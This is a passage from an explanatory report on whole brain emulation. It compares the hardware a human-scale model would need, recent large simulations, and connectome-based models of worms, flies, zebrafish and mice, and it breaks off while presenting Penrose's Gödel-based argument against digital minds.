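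If the program updated a synapse only when a spike arrived, it would need 10^15 updates, ten thousand times fewer. This is probably why Zanichelli and colleagues are more enthusiastic about event-driven methods than Sandberg and Bostrom were. Zanichelli's group expects these methods to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, mostly at the synapses.

A program can also combine the methods by updating neurons at fixed steps and synapses only when spikes arrive. This helps with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously and are hard to predict with a formula. However, few GPU programs support event-driven calculation yet, and in a dense network with many spikes, managing the queue can offset much of the computation saved.

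### What a human-sized model would need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two models. The simpler model has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose currents rise and fade. The more complex model has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and its synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly after repeated use. Both leave out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia. Even the complex model isn't an upper limit, because a highly detailed neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

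For a mouse, they estimate that a simulation would need 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. The last column below applies those figures to the human brain's 86 billion neurons. This extrapolation is rough because human neurons may have more synapses and more complicated branches than mouse neurons.

| | Per mouse neuron | Mouse brain (70 million neurons) | Human brain (86 billion neurons) |
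|---|---|---|---|
| Processing (FLOP/s) | 0.3 to 4 million | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 15 to 30 kilobytes | 1 to 2 | 1,300 to 2,600 |

A Blackwell Ultra chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In theory, 10 to 140 of these chips could do the calculations for the human model, but holding the model in memory would take 4,500 to 9,000, so memory determines how many are needed.

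The figures in both rows may be too low. At 0.3 million FLOP/s per neuron, a program with 0.1-millisecond steps could perform only 30 operations per neuron in each step, too few to update thousands of synapses. The processing figures therefore seem to be based on event-driven synapses, which are updated only when a spike arrives. The memory figures cover only the quantities that change during the simulation. Storing where each synapse leads would take 37 bits per synapse, adding about 460 terabytes for 10^14 synapses or 4,600 for 10^15.

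Zanichelli and colleagues think a human model with time-driven synapses would need a cluster comparable to Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Colossus can in theory perform 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and at 80 gigabytes per chip it has about 8,000 terabytes of memory. In theory, that would be enough if the links between the chips were fast enough. The estimate excludes the work of fitting the model to a brain before running it, which nobody has been able to estimate reliably. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said a human emulation would probably need an entire data centre to itself.

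### The largest runs so far

Several groups have run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, or with very detailed neurons. The last column gives the seconds of computing needed for each second of brain activity.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
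| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not given |

Neuron counts alone are a poor measure of a brain simulation, as Eugene Izhikevich's run shows. It matched the human brain's number of neurons and synapses on a cluster of 27 processors, but one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. The cluster couldn't store 10^15 synapses, so the program generated each connection when it was needed and then discarded it. Sandberg and Bostrom call the method "rather ill suited for brain emulation", since a formula can't produce a real brain's connections.

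The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but only a tenth of its volume. Yamazaki and colleagues used Japan's K computer to simulate it with an average of only about 80 synapses per neuron, placed according to statistical rules. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Yamazaki's team tested the model on a reflex that steadies the eyes when the visual scene moves. The model's Purkinje cells, the main output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex, fired 50 to 80 times per second, within the range measured in animals.

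The Digital Twin Brain, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to modelling a particular person. It is based on MRI scans of one of the authors. The team divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks and used the scans to estimate how many neurons each block contained and how strongly the blocks were connected. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. At those speeds, an upload would need two to four months to live through a day.

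Memory limited how realistic the model could be. The 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, or about 224 terabytes in total, which is less than half of what is needed just to list the destinations of 10^14 synapses. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs, although they note that real neurons can have 10,000. They also left out the delays between neurons and any form of learning.

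The model reproduced the author's brain activity fairly well as measured by functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that reflect the combined activity of many neurons. At rest, the correlation between the simulated and real signals averaged 0.93. But Lu and colleagues had tuned the settings to match those signals, using a version with only 200 million neurons. They also found that a much larger network generated from the same statistics gave very similar results. If networks of such different sizes fit equally well, the fit can't show that individual neurons are connected correctly.

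In a second test, the author rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with his at 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Lu and colleagues derived the model's visual input from the author's own fMRI signals rather than from the pictures. Some of the information about his reactions may therefore have come directly from his brain.

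### A mouse cortex in more detail

The mouse cortex simulation has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the human-scale models, but each neuron is much more detailed. Researchers from the Allen Institute, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and other Japanese institutions presented it in November 2025. The model covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. The Fugaku supercomputer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

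Feng and colleagues report that the run sustained an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2 percent of Fugaku's speed in the standard supercomputer test. If that figure and the 32-fold slowdown describe the same run, each neuron needed

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ÷ (9 × 10^6) = 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP

per second of brain activity. For 86 billion neurons, the total would be 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s in real time. This is close to the earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10^21 for a whole brain of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with ten thousand compartments each, even though the mouse neurons had far fewer compartments. One explanation is that the mouse model does more work in each compartment. The extrapolation may also be too high, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that need fewer compartments than those in the cortex.

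Arkhipov thinks Fugaku could hold a simulation of a macaque monkey's brain, which has about 6 billion neurons. But he told GeekWire that a simulation can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong. The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and it includes only a rough version of the sensory signals to the cortex.

### Why none of them is an upload

None of these models is an emulation of anyone, because researchers didn't copy the connections from an individual brain. They used averages from many animals or estimates from MRI, then had a computer assign the connections between neurons. In the Digital Twin Brain, an average block contains about 3.6 million neurons. The scans of the author's brain could show that two blocks were strongly connected, but not which neurons in one were linked to which in the other. If his memories depend on those links, the model doesn't contain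 them.

CerebroSim has the same limitation and takes advantage of it. Its synapses are random and never change, so the computer can store a short recipe and recreate each group of synapses when needed. In a test on part of the model, this reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. Another technique, which only removes empty entries from the index of connections, reduced it to 65 percent.

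The first technique wouldn't work for an upload, because the scan would supply a specific list of connections that no recipe could recreate, and learning would keep changing them. On these figures, a model with a real person's wiring would need about three times as much memory as a random one of the same size. The second technique would still work, because it doesn't depend on the connections being random.

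A faster machine would not have turned any of these models into an upload either. With unlimited computing power, Lu and colleagues could have given every neuron 10,000 inputs and run the model in real time, but they would still have had to guess where the connections went.

### Conventional processors, GPUs and neuromorphic chips

The K computer, Fugaku and LineShine all use conventional processors, which can run almost any kind of model and usually have plenty of memory, though much of it is slow. Each LineShine node has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory but only 64 gigabytes of the faster kind. Feng and colleagues sped up their simulation by putting the most heavily used data in the faster memory.

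GPUs contain thousands of simple units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once, which makes them good at updating millions of similar neurons. Lu and colleagues found that a single GPU ran networks of 2 to 10 million neurons about ten times as fast as NEST, a widely used brain simulation program, did on one conventional processor. GPUs are less suited to delivering spikes, because spikes go to scattered places in memory. When several spikes reach the same neuron at once, the program also has to stop their updates from overwriting each other.

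Neuromorphic chips are designed to work more like networks of neurons. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, communicate by spikes and compute mostly when a spike arrives. This avoids much of the memory wall, but existing systems are small compared with a human brain. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

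It would take about 75 Hala Points to match the number of neurons in a human brain. To match even the lower estimate of its synapses would take

10^14 ÷ (1.28 × 10^11) ≈ 780,

and the higher estimate of 10^15 would take 7,800. Synapses are the limit here, just as they are for ordinary computers. Intel gives Hala Point's maximum power as 2.6 kilowatts, so 780 of them would use about 2 megawatts, a tenth as much as the first exascale supercomputers (machines capable of 10^18 FLOP/s). That comparison flatters the neuromorphic system, since it would be running much simpler neurons than a supercomputer could.

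Specialised hardware can also be fast. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system, neuroAIx, that ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. The patch has only about 80,000 neurons, though, and traffic between chips grows quickly in larger networks. Lu and colleagues doubt that current neuromorphic systems could manage a whole human brain, because the hardware is too small and the brain's long-range connections are so uneven.

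The greater risk is building a chip that can't run the model an emulation needs. A circuit designed for simple spiking neurons would be of little use if an emulation turned out to need detailed dendrites or dozens of chemical signals. Programmable chips use more energy, but researchers can change the model without replacing the hardware. Neuromorphic hardware will make more sense for emulation once researchers know which details matter.

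### How the 2008 forecasts turned out

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom predicted when $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level of detail. They assumed that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years. For processing they used two trends: a fast one from supercomputers, with tenfold growth about every 3.7 years, and a slower one from ordinary computers, with tenfold growth every 6.4 years. They also worked out how much sooner a $1 billion project could afford the same hardware. For a spiking model, the forecasts were:

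| Requirement | For $1 million | For $1 billion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 terabytes of memory | 2019 | 2005 | Cost about $24 million to $32 million in 2019 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s, fast trend | 2019 | 2008 | First ranked machine in 2022, for about $600 million |
| 10^18 FLOP/s, slow trend | 2042 | 2023 | The same machine |

The memory forecast was much too optimistic. It implied a price of about 12 cents per gigabyte in 2019, when ordinary computer memory cost around $3 to $4. The fast trend for processing was even more clearly wrong. Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, which the roadmap mentions, ran at 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would have taken almost 600 Roadrunners, costing nearly $60 billion.

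The slow trend did well. For a budget of $600 million, it gives

2042 − 6.4 × log₁₀(600) ≈ 2024.

Frontier, the first exascale machine in the public rankings, cost about that much and appeared in 2022. Others soon followed. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) reports that the German supercomputer JUPITER, with a speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, ranked only fifth in June 2026.

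These rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than a brain model may need. Progress has been faster at lower precision. Around 400 Blackwell Ultras can reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and would cost $16 million at an assumed $40,000 each. The slow trend would not have reached that price until about 2034. Twenty of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips can reach the same speed with four-bit numbers, perhaps for close to $1 million. But a four-bit number has only sixteen possible values, which is probably too few to represent a neuron's voltage.

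In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious obstacle than memory. They also warned that communication between processors could slow down a brain model, but they didn't include this slowdown in their price forecasts. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammal brains.

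A model with detailed electrical activity inside each neuron would need 10^22 FLOP/s. The fast trend implied that $1 billion would buy this much computing power by 2022, but even Colossus, at 16-bit precision, is a hundred times too slow. The slow trend implies that the same budget will be enough by 2049, or by about 2043 if the model needs only 10^21 FLOP/s.

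## What have emulations of worms, flies, fish and mice shown?

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated an animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons. But models built from real wiring diagrams have predicted which neurons make a fruit fly eat or clean its antennae, so wiring seems to provide much of the information an emulation needs. Models of this size run on a single graphics card. They mostly lack data on how the neurons behave, and nobody knows which of the missing details matter.

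The table compares the four animals in order of brain volume. The last column gives the largest share of one animal's neurons that researchers have recorded at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, from about ten individuals | About half |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Whole brain, but not cell by cell |
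| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, with checking unfinished | About 80 percent |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 percent |

### The worm

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team's computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles, and combines parts of five animals. Researchers have since mapped individual worms and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

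Critics of brain emulation often ask why nobody has turned this map into a working emulation of the worm in forty years. Schons answers that the map lacks numbers a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse, and that the worm's neural activity is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. One of the best datasets covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images per second. Electrodes are much faster but can record only a few cells at a time in a dissected, motionless worm.

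The wiring also doesn't reliably predict where signals go. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

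Some models do reproduce simple behaviour. OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011, connects a nervous system to a simulated body that can crawl, but the body sends no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 neurons, each divided into very small compartments, and a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does, and it loses this ability if researchers remove its synapses.

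BAAIWorm's developers checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five representative cells. They then used software to adjust the synapses until the network's activity looked right. This shows that the worm's wiring can produce zigzag crawling with suitable synapse settings, but a real worm's settings may be different.

Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's brain activity without using its wiring. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Every doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. Predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, means looking nine times as far ahead. If that requires an error nine times smaller, the amount of data would have to grow by a factor of

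2^(log 9 ÷ log 1.57) ≈ 29,

which is more than 8,000 worms. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar figure of 8,400.

The worm is therefore good evidence that a connectome alone is not enough for emulation, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because nobody has collected the other measurements needed. In 2023, a group led by Gal Haspel proposed activating every neuron in turn and recording the effects, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

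### A working model of the fly's brain

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its errors.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map, with about 127,400 neurons, into a running model. Every neuron follows the same integrate-and-fire rule:

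dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g/τ.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is its input. The voltage returns to rest over about T = 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over τ = 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts.

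A resting neuron therefore has to rise by 7 millivolts. Solving the equations shows that a sudden input raises the voltage by at most 16 percent of the input's size, so the number of excitatory synapses that must act at the same moment is about

7 ÷ (0.16 × 0.275) ≈ 160.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats. The other values came from the connectome, from earlier measurements, and from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

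### What the 91 percent figure measures

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 percent were correct. Most of the predictions came from a single test. The team used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding area of living flies' brains and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They then activated the same types in the model and checked whether MN9 fired.

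| | Real flies lifted the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But most types don't lift the proboscis, so always guessing "no lift" would have been correct for 92 types, or 87 percent. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do lift it, with only one false positive. On the other 58 predictions, its accuracy was 84 percent.

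Two further results suggest that much of the behaviour comes from the wiring itself. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar signals activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the strengths were correct. Earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed it.

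The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless the neurons it targets are already firing. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever background inhibition or chemical signals matter.

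Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons in the virtual brain, or about 0.4 percent. The 91 percent score is for predictions about feeding and antennal grooming, and most of a fly's behaviour was never tested.

### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026). The 91% figure matches the score from the 2024 study, which tested a brain model with no body.

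Two days later, Eon Systems published a more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Five people, including Philip Shiu, built the virtual fly by connecting his group's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and if the right output neurons respond, the body starts its grooming routine.

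A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon's program reads only a few of them, for functions such as turning, walking forward and grooming. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, which others trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The virtual fly also has a model of the visual system, but Eon Systems describes its activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on behaviour.

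The virtual fly can't learn because its synapses never change, and Andregg acknowledges that it can't form long-term memories. It also largely lacks hunger, tiredness and hormones, so it can't respond differently to the same food after a meal. Eon Systems accepts that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, rejected the claim that a fruit fly had been uploaded. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it argues that the body model could hide almost any fault in the brain model. If the body model can already walk and groom, even random signals might produce fly-like behavior. The foundation wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity in living flies, including when the fly is not performing a task.

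A later experiment supports this criticism. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a virtual animal with a worm's connectome and a fly's body. The researchers trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the animal walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so this walking is not evidence of how a worm's brain works.

The realistic walking in Eon's video is therefore almost no evidence that the brain model is right. The simulated fly's choice of when to groom or eat is better supported, because Shiu and colleagues had already tested the model's grooming and feeding circuits against living flies.

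None of this would show that the model reproduces one particular fly. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. To test whether a model can reproduce an individual, as mind uploading would require, researchers could record which way a fly tends to turn, map its brain, and see whether a model built from the map turns the same way.

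### The male fly and the missing nerve cord

The 2024 map covered only the brain, so Eon's team couldn't follow commands through the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest complete map so far by number of neurons. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord is also available, so researchers can compare the sexes and begin to measure how much individuals differ.

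Hobbyists soon connected the male map to video games and robots. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), by one of these hobbyists, describes running all 166,700 neurons on an Nvidia RTX 3070 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2021. The card simulates 20 milliseconds of brain activity in about 14 milliseconds. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, who looked into several of these projects, writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

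Janelia researchers are also working on a better connection between brain and body. China Science Daily (2026) reported on a model that Mason McGill presented at a neuroscience conference that November. The team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons directly also made the virtual fly turn. The similar neural activity is stronger evidence than a realistic walk, because it shows that the model resembles the animal internally.

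### Zebrafish larvae

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch most of its brain at work. They breed fish whose neurons glow when calcium enters them, which happens after a neuron fires. This method is slow, usually taking one to four images of the whole brain per second, while each firing, or spike, lasts about a thousandth of a second. A faster technique that detects voltage directly can take more than 200 images per second, but so far it covers only a quarter to a third of the brain, in a single fish.

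ZAPBench, a public test released in 2025, measures how well a program can predict neural activity in a larval zebrafish. It uses a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in one larva. With its head fixed in place, the fish watched moving patterns, flashes and other scenes under nine sets of conditions. Programs train on part of the recording from eight of these conditions, then predict the rest, including the ninth condition, which is left out of training.

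Zanichelli and colleagues describe a program that predicts the raw video instead of first picking out individual neurons. It did better than other methods when it was given only a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when it was given more. Under the unfamiliar condition, it predicted the next image better than later ones. Training it first on data from two other fish didn't help.

A shortage of data may explain much of this. At one image per second, two hours of recording gives

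7,200 × 70,000 ≈ 5 × 10^8 measurements,

but there are

70,000 × 70,000 ≈ 5 × 10^9 possible connections among the neurons.

A program that infers the connections from activity alone has ten times as many unknowns as measurements. A connectome would eliminate most of those unknowns. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same larva. A fully checked map of a zebrafish brain is still in progress.

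Models that include wiring work for small parts of the fish. One used about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem of a single larva and correctly predicted how different groups of neurons in 20 other larvae respond to eye position. Another model, simZFish, controlled a swimming body and later a physical robot, and both could hold their position in flowing water by sight. However, simZFish represents groups of neurons as single units and gets its connections from recordings, not from a connectome.

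### The mouse

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The MICrONS consortium first recorded about 75,000 of its neurons for nearly 20 hours while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked the axons of only about 1,700 neurons.

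MICrONS lets researchers compare what a neuron did with how it was connected. They can't do the same for a whole mouse brain, because microscopes can't show individual cells deep inside living tissue. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons twice a second, or two million readings a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion, 7,000 times as many.

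Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex. It predicted how neurons would respond to videos that were not in its training data, and most of the network could be reused for new mice. The network is a simulation rather than an emulation because its connections are not those of the mouse's brain.

The Allen Institute built a model of part of the mouse visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, using statistical rules to connect them because no complete wiring map was available. Experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. But its electrical currents didn't match recordings from real mice until another team adjusted the strength of its connections and added feedback from other brain areas. The larger mouse cortex model that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer also relied on estimated wiring.

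The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Schons's newer estimate is $100 million. An American project is now trying to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two of the fastest electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues think 40 to 50 of these microscopes could image the whole brain in the same time, although scaling up in proportion to the brain's volume of about 450 cubic millimetres gives 90 microscopes.

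### Digital twins of human brains

Researchers increasingly use the term "digital twin" for a computer model of one person's brain. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), an article about a review of the field, explains that a full digital twin would learn, adapt and respond as the original does. Such a twin would be close to an upload, but it would keep changing alongside a living person. The science writer Vera Makarova (2026) names three obstacles. Two of them, observing a living brain in enough detail and gathering all the necessary data, would remain even with a faster computer. The third is updating the model as the person changes.

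The digital twins that exist today are far simpler. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported in November that an international team had built them from the brain scans of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each twin divides the brain into 90 regions and is tuned so that its simulated scan resembles the person's real one. The twins helped the team find differences between healthy people and people with dementia. But each region stands for nearly a billion neurons on average, so a twin can't contain anyone's memories. The team hasn't yet tested whether the twins can predict how a person's brain will change.

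Stanford University has a more ambitious plan to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that doubts remain about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

### Is computing power the obstacle?

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating small animals. As a rough guide, the table below applies Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for a mouse neuron, from the previous section, to the smaller animals.

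| Animal | Processing (FLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 9 × 10^7 to 1.2 × 10^9 | 5 to 9 megabytes |
| Zebrafish larva | 3 × 10^10 to 4 × 10^11 | 1.5 to 3 gigabytes |
| Fruit fly | 4 × 10^10 to 6 × 10^11 | 2 to 4 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | 1 to 2 terabytes |

The first three would fit easily on one 288-gigabyte Blackwell Ultra chip, with room for much more detail. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with ten thousand compartments needs about 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so a whole fly brain made of them would need

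140,000 × 1.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

That is below the chip's peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but real programs run well below peak, so the model might need dozens of chips. Researchers already have enough computing power for a fly model this detailed, but they don't know which ion channels to put in each compartment.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a lack of computing power to be among the main obstacles to brain emulation. For worms and flies, powerful enough hardware became available before the knowledge needed to use it. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data is now a more fundamental limit than hardware. They recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, then using those data to find out which details a model can leave out.

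Hardware becomes a problem again with mammals. One Blackwell Ultra is fast enough to run the mouse model in the table, but holding the model in memory would take four to seven. Schons estimates that a very simple mouse model would need about 20 GPUs and a human one 20,000. Most of the human model's running time would still go to moving data.

The processing figures for mammals may also be too low. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues give 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a mouse and about 10^19 for a human in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a web summary of their report. They don't explain the difference, but the higher figures would make sense if the program updated every synapse at every time step. A mouse brain would have about 2 × 10^11 synapses at the density found in the cortex, and updating each one 10,000 times per second would total 2 × 10^15 updates per second.

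Better data would also require more computing, because researchers have to run a model many times to find settings that match their recordings. Suppose, for illustration, that finding them took 10,000 runs of one hour each, in real time. A fly model on one chip would need 10,000 chip-hours. A human model on 20,000 chips would need 200 million, which would take a data centre with 100,000 chips about 12 weeks.

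## Could it be that no digital computer would suffice?

It could be, but the case against digital computers is much weaker for behaviour than for consciousness. Nobody has found anything the brain does that a computer couldn't imitate in principle, but no accepted test could show whether the imitation would experience anything. Every capacity estimate so far is based on the assumption that some amount of computation is enough, and if that is wrong, a faster computer won't help.

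### What the estimates take for granted

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind whole brain emulation. The last column gives what would follow if each one were false.

| Assumption | Meaning | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything about the mind depends on physical facts | Emulation might still work, since some non-physical theories allow for it |
| Multiple realisability | The same mental state can occur in different materials | An emulation might behave like the person and experience nothing |
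| Computability | A computer could in principle calculate all the brain activity that affects behaviour | No digital computer could reproduce the behaviour |
| Non-organicism | Knowing the parts and their interactions is enough | Researchers would first have to understand the brain as a whole |
| Scale separation | A model can ignore everything below some level of detail | No model at a coarser level would be an emulation |
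| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts well enough to model them | The model would run but give wrong results |
| Simulation tractability | People could build a computer able to run the model | The model would be correct but useless |
| Brain-centredness | A model needs only the brain and some of the body | The model would have to include the whole body |

The computability assumption rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, an unproven claim about physics. The thesis is that an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time could calculate anything a physical process can.

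*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) separates what it takes to simulate the brain's physical activity from what it takes to produce awareness. Someone can consistently hold that computation is enough to simulate that activity but not to produce awareness. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that it is enough for either.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. For any such system F, a mathematician can construct a sentence, G(F), that is true if F is consistent but that F can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind isn't a computer, because a computer's reasoning follows some system F, while a person can apparently see that G(F) is true (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument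 about Gödel's Theorem*).

The standard reply is that people can see only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. If a person's reasoning follows some system F, that system may be as complicated as a brain. Chalmers sees no reason to think that anyone shown such a system could tell whether it was consistent. Penrose answers that people would recognise each of its axioms and rules as valid. But a brain simulation need not contain recognisable axioms. It might be a huge program that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no".

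Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers finds more challenging. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. My reasoning is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. F must then be sound, and so must F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
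3. G(F′) must therefore be true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove G(F′).
5. But I have just worked out G(F′) from the same assumption, so I can do something that F′ can't.
6. I am therefore not F, and the same goes for any other system.

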